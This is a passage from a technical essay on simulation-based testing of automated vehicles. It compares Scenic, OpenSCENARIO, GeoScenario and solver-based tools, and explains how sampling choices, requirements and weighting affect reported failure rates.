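        terminate after 30 seconds
    compose:
        do choose {Crossing(): 2, ParkedCar(): 1}
```

The behaviour `CrossRoad` is an ordinary function except that it pauses at every `take` or `wait` until the next time step. Scenic makes a behaviour's random draws during the run, when it reaches the line that contains them, so moving a line can change what the program means. Here each pedestrian gets one value of `pace` and keeps it. If that line were in the inner loop, each pedestrian would get a new pace ten times a second. The average speed over a five-second walk would then be between about 1.4 and 1.6 m/s in nearly every run, so the test would include almost no pedestrians who were slow or fast overall.

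Scenic checks the condition after `interrupt when` at the start of every step. While the condition holds, the lines below it run in place of the `try` block, which later resumes where it stopped. The Scenic tutorial *Dynamic Scenarios* uses this to build a driver from three layers: lane following, overtaking if an obstacle is near, and collision avoidance if a crash is less than five seconds away. Later clauses take precedence over earlier ones, so the driver can stop overtaking to avoid a crash and then finish overtaking. If one `try` block contains another, the outer block's interrupts take precedence, so a tester can add a sudden stop to a library driver without editing the library.

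A behaviour can fail when it resumes after an interruption. For example, a car that has swerved onto a pavement has no lane to follow when lane following restarts. A scenario author can therefore give a behaviour an invariant, such as "the car is on the road", which Scenic checks whenever the behaviour resumes. If the invariant is false, Scenic discards the run unless the author has specified how to recover.

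The monitor `NoLongWait` counts the steps in which the car stands still and discards the run if the count exceeds 100 (ten seconds).

`Main` starts one of two smaller scenarios. `ParkedCar`, whose definition the listing leaves out, puts a parked car on the hard shoulder and has the precondition that the road has one. The weights make the pedestrian twice as likely as the parked car, but Scenic's *Composing Scenarios* explains that `do choose` considers only scenarios whose preconditions hold, so the pedestrian always appears on a road without a shoulder. If half the sampled roads have no shoulder, the pedestrian's chance of appearing rises from 67% to 83%, although the weights are still 2 and 1. Scenarios can also run in parallel or one after another, and one scenario can interrupt another or temporarily replace an agent's behaviour.

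### The simulator as part of the environment model

A dynamic Scenic program doesn't describe how a car accelerates. Fremont and colleagues left this out because aircraft, cars and underwater vehicles obey different physics, and they acknowledge that the program in effect contains an unknown black-box function as a result. This makes standard inference methods for probabilistic programs hard to apply. Scenic can run forwards from random choices to a collision, but it can't work out from a collision which choices would cause it, and no one can prove from the program alone that no collision will occur.

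In the formula S ∥ E ⊨ Φ, the environment E is the program together with the simulator. A program written for Scenic's general driving library runs unchanged in the simulators CARLA and LGSVL, or in a simple physics simulator that comes with Scenic. However, half throttle may produce a different acceleration in each simulator, and a lorry that stops in time in one may not in another. A failure rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of program, simulator and simulator settings.

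### Requirements that the ego can influence

Suppose the author of the pedestrian program cares only about close encounters and adds this line to `Crossing`:

```
require eventually (distance from ego to walker) < 8
```

`require eventually` requires a condition to hold at some moment of the run, and `require always` requires it to hold at every moment. Scenic 3 also accepts combinations, such as "the second car stays out of the junction until the first has entered". If a run violates a requirement, Scenic discards the simulation and samples another. It can stop as soon as an `always` condition fails, but it must run to the end to establish that an `eventually` condition never held. Each simulation in *VAST* took 103 to 155 seconds, so 40 complete but discarded runs of that length would take between 69 and 103 minutes.

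There is a more serious cost. Requirements on the starting scene select among situations before the ego has done anything. A requirement on the run selects after the ego has acted, so the ego's own driving helps to determine which runs remain. If C is the required condition, the tester measures

P(failure | C) = P(failure and C) / P(C),

and P(C) differs from one ego to another.

Suppose a cautious car is tested in 100 simulations. In 40 of them it stops well short, lets the pedestrian cross and walk on, and never comes within 8 metres, so Scenic discards those runs. The tester sees only the other 60, in which the car hits the pedestrian 3 times, and reports a failure rate of 5%, although the car failed in only 3% of the situations it faced. A bolder car faces the same 100 situations, comes within 8 metres in all of them and hits the pedestrian in 4. Its reported failure rate is 4%, so it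 appears safer than the cautious car.

The 5% correctly measures how often this car fails once it is close to a pedestrian, but it is misleading as the failure rate of the whole scenario or as a basis for ranking cars.

The same thing can happen less visibly. In the program above, a car that stops 5 metres from the pedestrian makes the pedestrian freeze. If the car then waits for the pedestrian to move, neither will move again. A tester would want to know about this deadlock, but `NoLongWait` discards the run after ten seconds. Similarly, if the ego forces another car off the road, Scenic may discard the run because the other car has violated its invariant. The problem is worst when a tester writes the safety specification as a requirement. With `require always (distance from ego to walker) > 3`, Scenic would discard every collision and the failure rate would be zero. Even a requirement that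 mentions only other agents may depend on the ego, for instance if a lorry must brake during the run but brakes only when the ego gets close.

A tester can avoid the problem by putting requirements only on the starting scene and on events that the ego cannot affect. For everything else, the tester can use Scenic's `record` statements, which save a value without discarding the run. The tester then keeps all 100 runs and reports that the car came close in 60 and failed in 3, so a reader can calculate either rate. If the requirement has to stay, the tester should at least publish the number of discarded runs.

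Another remedy is to start the other agent's movement when the car under test reaches a set distance or place. The pedestrian in the program sets off when the car is 20 metres away, so slow and fast cars both meet a pedestrian at that distance. GeoScenario's *Scenario Orchestration* recommends triggers at fixed places on the road for the same purpose, because a pedestrian who starts at a fixed time may miss the car altogether. Neither method forces the car to come closer than the trigger distance or shows how often real pedestrians step out at that distance.

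### A red-light runner in CARLA

Fremont and colleagues tested a complete control loop with a dynamic program in CARLA. The ego was a driving agent included with the simulator that plans and steers but reads the true state of the world instead of using perception. In the scenario, the ego approaches a junction to turn right, its light turns green, and a crossing car runs the red light. The crossing car is reactive and slows down to keep a minimum distance from any car in front of it.

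The program randomly varied three things: the four-way junction on the map, the crossing car's speed (uniform between 5 and 12 m/s), and the distance between the two cars at which the light changed (uniform between 10 and 20 metres). The specification required the cars to stay more than 5 metres apart at all times. In 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, the ego car violated this requirement in about 21% of runs on Town05 and about 17% on Town03.

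Some of these violations may have been harmless, so the figures are not collision rates: two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are less than 5 metres apart. The difference between the maps is probably real, since the sampling error for each is below two percentage points on 2,000 runs, and the junctions may explain it. The ego failed most often where the roads had four lanes and the turning radius was about 6.5 metres. In repeated tests there, the two cars often merged into the same lane at the same time.

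The distance at which the light changed influenced failures most. Fremont and colleagues place most failures between 15 and 25 metres, but the stated range is 10 to 20, so one of the two must be a mistake.

### What VerifAI adds to sampling

VerifAI, a toolkit from the same research group, evaluated these runs. In Seshia, Kim and Fremont (2020), Scenic describes the environment, while VerifAI holds the specification and the algorithms for testing against it. VerifAI gives each run a robustness value, ρ, which measures how clearly the run met the specification. For the rule in the CARLA test, one can take ρ as the smallest distance between the cars, in metres, minus 5. A closest approach of 3 metres then gives ρ = −2, a violation, and one of 5.5 metres gives ρ = 0.5, a near miss.

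VerifAI can use these robustness values to decide what to try next, whereas plain sampling ignores them and makes each run independent of the last. Writing `VerifaiRange(5, 12)` in place of `Range(5, 12)`, for example, marks a parameter for the search. One method, cross-entropy optimisation, starts from a given distribution and moves probability towards parameter values that produced low robustness. Another, the multi-armed bandit, balances parameter values that have led to failures against those it has hardly tried. Near misses guide the search even before it has found a violation, which helps most when failures are rare.

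The search does not control values that a behaviour draws during the run, such as a pedestrian's pace drawn with `Range`, so one run may fail and another pass with the same chosen parameters. As with the taxiing aircraft, the share of failures found by such a search is not a failure rate.

### How GeoScenario describes a driver

In the first version of GeoScenario, a vehicle followed a path drawn by the scenario's author, and triggers could start it or change its speed or path. In *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing*, Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues (2022) compared fixed trajectories with a reactive model of driver and vehicle on 18 types of vehicle-to-vehicle pre-crash situation, taken from a catalogue by the US road safety agency NHTSA. Fixed trajectories could express only 4 of the 18 effectively. They were especially impractical for lane changes and crossing paths, which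 depend on where the ego vehicle is at the time. The reactive model handled all 18 apart from one variant.

The model became part of GeoScenario2. Its upper layer is a behaviour tree, in which each branch pairs a condition with a manoeuvre. GeoScenario2's *Behavior Layer* gives the example of a standard driver who stops if the destination is near, otherwise stops if the light ahead is red, otherwise follows the vehicle in front if there is one, and otherwise keeps a set speed. The tree runs the first branch that applies, whereas Scenic runs the last interrupt clause that applies. The language has a built-in condition for a four-way stop where all the drivers are waiting for each other. After five seconds, a driver risks going first with a default probability of 5%. A Scenic author would have to write such a rule by hand.

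The lower layer turns the chosen manoeuvre into motion. GeoScenario2's *Maneuver Models* describes a planner that generates several possible end states, such as slightly different speeds a few seconds ahead, and connects the present state to each with a fifth-degree polynomial, whose six coefficients are just enough to match position, speed and acceleration at both ends. The planner then removes curves that collide, leave the lane or exceed the acceleration limits, and picks the one that scores best under weights for criteria such as comfort and speed.

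A range of target speeds therefore works differently from a range in Scenic. It supplies candidates to a planner that picks the best one, so widening the range may add little variety to the traffic.

Queiroz and colleagues criticise Scenic, among other languages, for describing what must happen in a scenario without describing how a vehicle moves. This was true of Scenic's static version but is only partly true of the dynamic version, in which a behaviour can calculate throttle and steering at every step. The vehicle's response to those commands still depends on the simulator. GeoScenario2 removes this dependence because its model outputs position, velocity, acceleration and heading directly, so the same plan produces the same motion in any simulator that accepts it. However, ice in the simulator has no effect on the vehicle unless GeoScenario2's model accounts for it, whereas a lorry controlled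 by Scenic would skid if the simulator models tyres.

### Testing planners against ranked rules

Drivers sometimes have to break one rule to keep a more important one, for example by crossing a lane marking to avoid a fallen cyclist. A single specification such as "stay 5 metres apart" cannot express this. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) combines 227 Scenic programs with 19 ranked driving rules. Two hundred of the programs cover common manoeuvres around two other vehicles, and half of these also include a pedestrian. The other 27 reconstruct near-accidents from collision reports by companies that test automated cars in California.

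In the default ranking, rules that directly protect people, such as those against collisions, come first, followed by rules about staying on the proper part of the road. Progress and comfort come last. Users can reorder whole groups of rules, for instance to let an ambulance drive against traffic. Chang and colleagues left out progress and comfort and compared the ranking with human judgements of which of two trajectories was better. The ranking agreed with the human judgements on 80.9% of pairs, which is close to the rate at which individual people agree with the majority, about 84%.

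Each rule has the weight 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, so three rules in strict order have weights 4, 2 and 1. A run's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules the ego breaks, divided by the largest possible sum. In a strict order, the top rule outweighs all the others combined, so the error value exceeds 0.5 exactly when the ego breaks that rule. The real ranking contains ties, so 0.5 is only a rough guide. The error value also ignores how badly the ego breaks each rule.

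They tested two planners in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator. One follows a given path by fixed rules, and the other is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. For each program, VerifAI's bandit search chose 30 sets of parameters, giving 6,810 runs per planner.

| Scenarios | Planner | Mean error value | Runs with at least one broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Rule-based | 0.127 | 76.6% |
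| | Learned | 0.134 | 96.9% |
| Common, with pedestrian | Rule-based | 0.124 | 86.4% |
| | Learned | 0.161 | 97.7% |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 0.470 | 99.3% |
| | Learned | 0.252 | 96.5% |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 0.265 | 98.0% |
| | Learned | 0.105 | 92.7% |

The last column is less alarming than it looks, because it counts a breach of a low-ranking rule in the same way as a crash. The error values are more useful. The learned planner did somewhat worse than the rule-based planner in common situations, but in near-accidents its error value was about half as large, or less. This comparison also needs caution, because the search adapts to the planner it is testing, so the two planners may have faced different parameters.

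Some of the failures may also come from how the programs describe the agents. In a sample program that Chang and colleagues print, the search varies seven parameters, three of which control the ego (its target speed, its braking force and the distance at which it brakes). A failure there may reveal poor ego settings rather than a difficult situation. The two other cars follow their lanes or routes at set speeds, and no interrupt makes them brake, so they could run into an ego that had stopped in front of them, which would count against the ego under the collision rule. Chang and colleagues met a similar case in the human judgements, where pedestrians walked up to the car and so made it breach its clearance rule. They suggest that a future version should distinguish violations that the ego starts from those that others start.

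## What an OpenSCENARIO file specifies, and what it leaves to the tool

A Scenic program describes a situation and determines how often each version of it comes up. Of ASAM's two standards, OpenSCENARIO XML keeps probabilities in a separate file, and OpenSCENARIO DSL has none built in. An XML file contains instructions for a simulator to carry out, whereas a DSL file contains conditions that a run must satisfy.

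### Events and triggers in OpenSCENARIO XML

One of the standard's worked examples, ASAM's *Cut-in*, has three cars on a straight two-lane road. The ego drives at 100 km/h in the right lane, 84 metres behind a car at the same speed. A faster car starts 100 metres behind the ego in the left lane, at 110 km/h. Once it is 20 metres ahead of the ego, it moves into the ego's lane along a prescribed trajectory. The file expresses all this as a storyboard, whose main elements appear in ASAM's *Storyboard and entities*:

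| Element | Role | In the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| `Init` | Sets the starting state | Positions and speeds of the three cars |
| `Act` | Holds a group of manoeuvres until a start trigger fires | Can start with the simulation |
| `ManeuverGroup` | Names the actors | The faster car |
| `Event` | Waits for a trigger, then starts its actions | The faster car is 20 metres ahead of the ego |
| `Action` | Changes something in the simulated world | The car follows the prescribed trajectory |

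A trigger contains groups of conditions. According to ASAM's *Conditions and triggers*, a group is true when all its conditions are true, and the trigger fires when at least one group is true. An author could make the car cut in when it is 20 metres ahead and the ego is driving faster than 80 km/h, or when 60 seconds have passed.

Because the trigger depends on the ego's position, the ego influences when the cut-in happens. If we ignore the cars' lengths, the faster car has to gain 120 metres, which takes about 43 seconds at a speed difference of 10 km/h. If the software under test drives at 105 km/h instead of 100, the cut-in happens after 86 seconds. At 110 km/h it never happens, and unless the author has defined a stop trigger, the run continues until the tool ends it.

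An author can also make a condition fire only when it changes from false to true, called a rising edge in the standard. A condition that is true from the start and stays true never fires.

According to ASAM's *Introduction* to version 1.4.0, the format has only rudimentary driver models and no advanced vehicle dynamics, doesn't specify how a simulator should interpret the weather, and can't express a test verdict. A car without a controller gets a default one, which maintains the car's speed and position in the lane. Taken literally, this rule would keep the car moving at the same speed even if the ego vehicle had stopped in front of it.

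Tools fill these gaps differently. CARLA's scenario_runner supports only some features of OpenSCENARIO 1.0, and its *OpenSCENARIO Support* page suggests writing pass/fail criteria as stop triggers. Another simulator would treat those criteria only as conditions for ending the run.

### The separate distribution file

An XML scenario can declare parameters, such as the faster car's speed, and a separate parameter value distribution file can vary them. According to ASAM's *Parameter value distribution file*, the tool computes the values when it loads the scenario and inserts them wherever the parameters occur. The tool therefore fixes these values before the run begins, whereas a Scenic behaviour can draw new values during the run.

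A *deterministic* distribution lists the values to try, one by one or as a range with a step width. If a file gives five speeds and four gaps, the tool runs all 20 combinations. The author can instead list complete sets of values, and the tool then runs only those sets. In both cases the file is a list of tests and contains no probabilities.

A *stochastic* distribution draws values at random. The built-in kinds are uniform, normal, log-normal, Poisson, histogram and a set of values with stated probabilities. The author can also set the random seed and the number of runs. Each distribution applies to one parameter and is independent of the others, so a file cannot directly specify that lorries brake suddenly more often in the rain. One workaround is to write separate distribution files for rain and dry weather and weight the results afterwards.

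Varying a parameter can also prevent an event without anyone noticing. Suppose a distribution file starts the faster car at a uniformly random position between 100 metres behind the ego and 50 metres ahead of it, and the cut-in triggers on a rising edge, when the car's lead goes from below 20 metres to above it. In 20% of runs the car starts more than 20 metres ahead, so the condition is true from the beginning. Unless the ego first catches up, the car never cuts in and the run counts as a pass. An ego that fails 10% of actual cut-ins would then have a reported failure rate of 8%.

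An XML scenario with a stochastic distribution file is closer to a Scenic program than a DSL model is, because its parameters have explicit probabilities. Those probabilities need not describe real traffic, however. For version 1.2.0, ASAM's *Parameter distributions* describes a distribution only as something that "hints at" how to vary a parameter across many test cases.

### A cut-in in the DSL

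The DSL originated in M-SDL, the Measurable Scenario Description Language, according to Borchers, Koopmann and colleagues (2024), in *TSC2CARLA*. ASAM's concept project had used M-SDL for its examples, with the caveat that the final format might differ. In the DSL, one could write a cut-in like this:

```
scenario cut_in:
    other: vehicle                          # the car that cuts in
    do parallel(overlap: equal):
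        sut.vehicle.drive()                 # the ego
        serial(duration: [10s..60s]):
            get_ahead: other.drive() with:
                lane(side_of: sut.vehicle, side: left)
                position(distance: [20m..100m], behind: sut.vehicle, at: start)
                position(distance: [10m..30m], ahead_of: sut.vehicle, at: end)
            change_lane: other.drive(duration: [2s..6s]) with:
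                lane(same_as: sut.vehicle, at: end)
                speed(speed: [60kph..100kph], at: end)
            one_of():
                hold: other.drive(duration: [3s..5s]) with:
                    speed(speed: [60kph..100kph])
                stop: other.drive() with:
                    speed(speed: 0kph, at: end)
```

The two vehicles are *actors*, a category that also includes pedestrians, traffic lights and the weather. `drive()` is an *action*, and the lines after `with` are *modifiers*, which restrict the action at its start, at its end or throughout. For example, the other car must be to the left of the ego throughout `get_ahead`, but must be 10 to 30 metres ahead only at the end.

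The operator `serial` puts phases one after another, and `parallel` makes them overlap. By default, parallel phases must start together but may end at different times, and `overlap: equal` makes them end together too. `one_of` lists alternatives, at least one of which has to fit the run. Here the alternatives are a car that holds its speed after the cut-in and one that brakes to a standstill.

The file gives no starting speeds and no road, and its only instruction for the ego is to drive. ASAM encourages such gaps. Its *Writing reusable scenarios* advises against hard-coding a map or location, and recommends labels such as `change_lane` so that someone else can adjust one phase from outside. A second file could, for instance, extend `cut_in` with a constraint that rules out motorcycles. The DSL also has commands for tracking which variants a series of tests has covered.

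### Which traces a model accepts

ASAM's *Semantics* chapter for version 2.0.0 defines the meaning of a DSL model as the set of traces the model accepts. A trace is a function from a finite interval of continuous time to states, and a state gives a value to every property of every actor.

For a serial composition of phases B₁, …, Bₙ with a total duration between d_min and d_max, the model accepts a trace τ of length T only if

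d_min ≤ T ≤ d_max, and there are times 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < tₙ = T such that each Bᵢ accepts the part of τ from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ.

In other words, there must be at least one way to cut the trace into consecutive pieces that fit the phases.

Suppose the ego drives at 90 km/h (25 m/s) and the other car starts 50 metres behind it in the left lane, at 108 km/h (30 m/s). The other car gains 5 metres a second, so it is 10 metres ahead after 12 seconds and 20 metres ahead after 14. It then moves right while slowing evenly to 72 km/h (20 m/s), crosses the lane marking at 16 seconds and finishes the manoeuvre at 18. It holds 72 km/h until the trace ends at 22 seconds.

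The cuts t₁ = 14 and t₂ = 18 are valid. `get_ahead` then ends with the car 20 metres ahead, `change_lane` takes 4 seconds and ends at a permitted speed, and `hold` takes another 4 seconds. But t₁ could lie anywhere between 12 and 16 seconds. The model accepts the trace if at least one pair of cuts is valid, so a tool that reports when the lane change began has to choose among the valid pairs.

A trace can satisfy an OpenSCENARIO file without matching what the file's author intended. In one of ASAM's examples, a car must start from a standstill and be travelling at 10 km/h at the end of a phase. ASAM points out that the car may exceed 10 km/h or even drive backwards during the phase, because the file restricts only the start and the end.

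### Why a rejected trace is not a failed test

Acceptance determines whether the intended situation took place. The verdict on the ego is a separate question, which testers can ask only about accepted traces. In the cut-in, the verdict might depend on the rule "no collision". Three versions of the ego then give three different results:

- If the ego brakes after the cut-in and keeps its distance, the model accepts the trace and the ego passes.
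- If the ego stays at 90 km/h, it closes the 20-metre gap at 5 m/s and hits the other car at 22 seconds. The model still accepts the trace, because the file puts no condition on how the ego drives, and the ego fails.
- If the ego speeds up to 108 km/h as soon as the other car draws level, the other car never gets 10 metres ahead unless it also speeds up. No valid t₁ exists, so the model rejects the trace and there is no verdict.

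ASAM mentions that the vehicle under test can cause a rejection, because the test system does not control it. The file's constraints may also contradict each other, for example by requiring a car to drive both faster and slower than 50 km/h, and then the model accepts nothing. A rejection can also occur because the simulator's driver model needs a gap of more than 10 metres to change lane.

A rejected trace can contain a crash. Suppose the ego swerves right to avoid the other car, leaves its lane and hits the barrier. The two cars no longer end `change_lane` in the same lane, so the model rejects the trace. A tester who drops all rejected traces would lose this crash, just as Scenic's requirements on a run can remove an ego's failures from the results. Rejected traces are therefore worth keeping and checking separately for collisions. The scenario's author could also tie the modifier to a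 fixed lane instead of the ego's lane.

### One file, several failure rates

The standard defines which traces are valid but not how a tool should choose among them. ASAM allows a simulation engine to produce a single valid run, a representative selection, or runs that reach a coverage goal quickly.

The other car's speed at the end of the lane change has the range `[60kph..100kph]`. Suppose the ego collides exactly when this speed is below 64 km/h. A tool that samples the range uniformly reports a failure rate of 10%, because the dangerous part is 4 km/h wide out of 40.

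Another tool concentrates on the ends of the speed range, where faults often occur. It takes 40% of its speeds from the lowest 4 km/h, 40% from the highest 4 km/h and the rest from the middle, and reports a 40% failure rate. A tool that makes a single run at 80 km/h reports no failures. All three tools comply with the standard and tested the same ego with the same file, but the file alone allows any failure rate from 0 to 100%.

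An agreement to sample "evenly" would not settle the matter either, because the result depends on which quantity a tool samples evenly. If it samples the car's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of the speed, the share of runs below 64 km/h is

(64² − 60²) / (100² − 60²) ≈ 7.8%.

If the tool samples the time the car takes to travel 100 metres, the share is 15.6%. A set of permitted speeds gives no reason to prefer any of these figures to the 10%.

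The existence of a failure does not depend on which tool found it. If one tool finds a collision at 62 km/h, that run belongs to the accepted set, and another tool with the same simulator and ego could reproduce it. A DSL model is therefore better suited to finding faults than to estimating how often they occur.

ASAM leaves the choice open because different uses need different methods. Specifying a set also means the author does not have to invent probabilities when nobody knows them. The same file can also serve as a monitor. ASAM's concept document called this a dual interpretation: a scenario should describe both how to make something happen and how to recognise that it has happened. A tester can thus use the file that generates cut-ins in simulation to look for them in a recording of real traffic.

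### What the DSL provides for distributions

The concept project had planned to include probabilities. Its document gave the example of a duration between 7 and 12.5 seconds. The distribution was uniform by default, but a scenario author could choose a normal distribution instead. If OpenSCENARIO had kept this default, the range in the cut-in would have meant much the same as Scenic's `Range(60, 100)`.

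The standard left out the default. ASAM's *Annex C* to version 2.1.0 states that some of the planned distribution functions are missing and shows how to replace them with external functions. ASAM's *Introduction* to version 2.2.0 (2026) still refers readers to the annex.

One of the annex's examples declares a function that returns a normally distributed speed and requires the ego's speed to equal the result. The function is written in C++, outside the scenario. Two companies that want the same distribution must therefore exchange the code as well as the file, and their tools must call the code in the same way.

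The annex has no rule for a random draw that violates a constraint. Suppose the function returns 63 km/h while another line limits the speed to 60. The tool could draw again, which would cut off the top of the distribution, or it could report that the scenario is inconsistent. In Scenic, the rule is to discard the draw and start again.

### Finding concrete tests with a solver

Before a simulator can run an abstract DSL scenario, a tool has to find values and movements that satisfy all its constraints. ASAM mentions one possible workflow, in which a tool turns abstract DSL descriptions into concrete XML files. Foretellix's commercial toolchain, Foretify, supports the DSL. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* presents RoadLogic as the first open-source framework that generates simulations from DSL scenarios.

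RoadLogic first translates a DSL file into a state machine whose transitions carry the file's constraints. For an overtaking manoeuvre, the constraints require one car to start behind another, then be in the lane to its left, then be ahead of it, and finally be ahead of it in the same lane. RoadLogic passes these constraints to a solver for answer set programming, a method in which a program searches for combinations that satisfy a given set of facts and rules.

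To make the search manageable, RoadLogic divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, and time into steps of, for example, one second. In each step, the solver chooses a change of speed for each car and decides whether it changes lane. Rules forbid collisions and stopping, and prevent a car from changing lanes in consecutive steps. The solver lengthens the plan one step at a time until it meets all the goals in order. A motion planner then turns the plan into a smooth, physically feasible drive, and a monitor built from the same state machine checks it. If the drive does not match the DSL file, RoadLogic rejects it and makes a new plan.

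In tests, RoadLogic generated 10 runs from each of seven specifications, including following, overtaking and avoiding an obstacle. All 70 runs satisfied their specifications, and generating them took minutes for most specifications. But the runs for each specification were very similar, because the solver searches depth-first and usually creates a new plan by changing only the last step of the old one.

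In a second experiment, they drew parameters such as the starting distance at random and gave the solver a separate problem for each draw, with 50 attempts per specification. The runs varied much more, but some violated the specification and others timed out, most often in an overtaking scenario where the slower car had to keep its lane. They measured the similarity of two runs by the share of road cells their cars had in common. This measure ignores timing, so two runs over the same cells at different speeds count as identical.

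The first experiment is a real example of the problem illustrated by the three invented tools. RoadLogic favoured certain overtaking manoeuvres because of its solver's search order, although nobody had decided that it should. A failure rate calculated from those runs would have reflected that order.

RoadLogic also produced a run that met the overtaking specification but was not a normal overtaking manoeuvre. The faster car moved to the left lane, passed the slower car and never moved back. The slower car moved to the left lane behind it, so the two ended in the same lane in the required order. The developers ruled this out by adding a constraint that keeps the slower car in its lane.

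ASAM left the precise meaning of actions in OpenSCENARIO 2.0.0 to implementers. RoadLogic defines `drive` as continuous forward movement, so it would reject the car that briefly reverses in ASAM's own example. It also requires parallel phases to cover the same period, although ASAM's default requires only that they start together. Two tools can therefore differ in which traces they accept for the same file, as well as in how often they produce each one.

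The same planner drove every car in these experiments. An independently developed ego could depart from the plan, so the monitor would probably reject more runs if one were used.

Borchers and colleagues start instead from Traffic Sequence Charts, a visual language in which an author draws a scenario as a series of traffic pictures. Each picture stands for conditions that hold for a while, and a hatched rectangle stands for a period in which anything may happen. Their running example has a car, a cyclist and the ego at a junction. At some moment the car must hide the cyclist from the ego, which drives at a constant 12.5 m/s.

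Their toolchain, TSC2CARLA, translates such a chart into a formula for an SMT solver. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. Such a solver looks for values, including real numbers, that make a logical formula true. To continue the cut-in, suppose the car starts *x* metres behind the ego and drives *d* m/s faster, and must be 10 to 30 metres ahead after 14 seconds. The formula is then

10 ≤ 14*d* − *x* ≤ 30,

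and one solution is *x* = 50 and *d* = 5. If the author adds that *x* is at least 80 and *d* at most 5, the solver can prove that there is no solution, because the car would still be at least 10 metres behind.

Borchers and colleagues generated test suites for three urban scenarios. To avoid sets of near-identical tests, they defined a distance between concrete scenarios and used it to compare several ways of varying scenarios. They then ran two of the suites with an automated driving system in CARLA. They describe the outcome as initial evidence that the method is feasible.

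### Solving compared with rejection sampling

Scenic's rejection sampling becomes slow when the requirements are strict and concern the run as well as the starting scene. Suppose a cut-in has to meet three independent conditions, each met in one run out of 20. Scenic would need 8,000 simulations on average to find one suitable run, which would take more than nine days at 100 seconds per simulation. A solver works from the conditions themselves, so it may quickly find a solution that random sampling would rarely produce.

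A solver can also prove that a set of constraints has no solution, at least within its simplified model of motion. Scenic instead stops after a set number of failed attempts, which does not show whether the scenario is impossible or just rare.

Rejection sampling can also treat the simulator as a black box, whereas a solver needs equations or a grid. Most importantly, rejection sampling preserves the program's distribution, while a solver returns a solution without indicating whether it is typical of that distribution.

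Scenic's agents choose their actions during the simulation, whereas TSC2CARLA computes the whole scenario beforehand. Borchers and colleagues point out that testers can therefore reuse the same TSC2CARLA suite for different systems. But the suite includes an assumption about how the ego drives. If a cautious ego slows down well before the junction, the other car may never hide the cyclist from it, and the test misses its purpose. Scenic's agents can react to such an ego, though Scenic may then discard the run for violating a requirement.

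RoadLogic's second experiment combines the two approaches by drawing some values at random and leaving the rest to the solver. The random values come from a known distribution, but timeouts may change that distribution among the completed tests. If a starting distance of 10 metres leads to a timeout more often than one of 20 metres, short distances will be under-represented in the results. Publishing the drawn values for both failed and successful attempts would let readers see how far the distribution had shifted.

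## Who writes the scenarios and where their probabilities come from

Scenic samples exactly the distribution that a program defines, but the program's author has to choose the numbers. The range `Range(2, 6)` for a lorry's braking rate looks the same whether it came from recorded traffic, an accident report or a guess. Authors may also want either an exposure distribution, which represents how often each situation occurs in real operation, or a test distribution, which concentrates the runs on situations likely to reveal a fault.

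Only an exposure distribution gives a failure rate directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that system A fails in 10% of sudden cut-ins and in 0.1% of all other encounters. If cut-ins make up 1% of encounters, its overall failure rate is

0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.20%.

If cut-ins make up 1% of encounters, the system fails in about 0.20% of all encounters. If they make up 3%, the same system fails in about 0.40%. A tester looking for faults might sensibly make half of all runs cut-ins. About 5% of the runs would then fail, which is 25 times the true rate on roads where cut-ins make up 1% of encounters.

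The same mistake can reverse a comparison. Suppose system B fails in 5% of cut-ins and 0.2% of other encounters. In the half-and-half tests it fails in 2.6% of runs, so it looks about twice as safe as A. But if cut-ins make up 1% of real encounters, B is less safe than A, failing in 0.25% of encounters compared with 0.20%. B is safer if cut-ins make up 3% of encounters, since it then fails in 0.34% compared with 0.40% for A.

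*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) avoids probabilities by measuring how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous. It shows that weighting the scenarios by their probabilities turns this measure into the crash rate, and argues that the two measures give roughly equivalent results for comparing highly automated vehicles. This can't hold for every pair of systems, because a measure without probabilities would rank A and B the same way at 1% and at 3%.

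Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose a separate test for each of the two purposes. The first checks basic competence. For cut-ins, they sort cases by how hard the ego must brake to avoid a collision, leave out the trivial and unavoidable ones, and sample the riskier cases more densely. To pass, the vehicle must avoid a collision in every sampled case. They report a pass with a stated level of confidence and do not derive a crash rate from it. The confidence depends on an assumption about untested cases, which for cut-ins is that a vehicle that passes one case would also pass the cases close to it. The second test estimates a crash rate. It also concentrates on dangerous moments, but corrects the estimate to account for this.

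### Turning test results into a failure rate

The correction is called importance weighting. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real operation and q(x) its probability in the tests. Let F(x) be 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it does not. For n runs drawn from q,

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

Suppose a tester runs system A 2,000 times, half of them in cut-ins, and cut-ins make up 1% of real encounters. A failure in a cut-in then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and any other failure has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. On average there are 100 cut-in failures and one other, so the estimate is

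(100 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 2,000 ≈ 0.20%.

If better data later show that cut-ins make up 3% of encounters, the tester can recalculate the weights and get 0.40% without running new simulations.

In a run where other agents act over time, every random action contributes to the weight. If the starting scenes have the same distribution in both cases, the weight is

w = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | sₜ) / q(aₜ | sₜ),

where aₜ stands for the agents' actions and sₜ for the scene at step t. The ego's software and the simulator do not appear in the formula. They respond to a given scene in the same way under both distributions, so their contributions cancel.

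The weighted estimate for system A is correct on average but not very precise. The single failure outside the cut-ins counts for as much as the 100 failures in them. In 37% of such test series, no failure would occur outside the cut-ins, and the estimate would be 0.10%. With two such failures, it would be 0.30%. The estimate is hardly more precise than one from 2,000 runs drawn directly from real traffic, even though the tests contained 50 times as many cut-ins. This is because half of A's real failures happen in ordinary encounters, which the tests undersampled.

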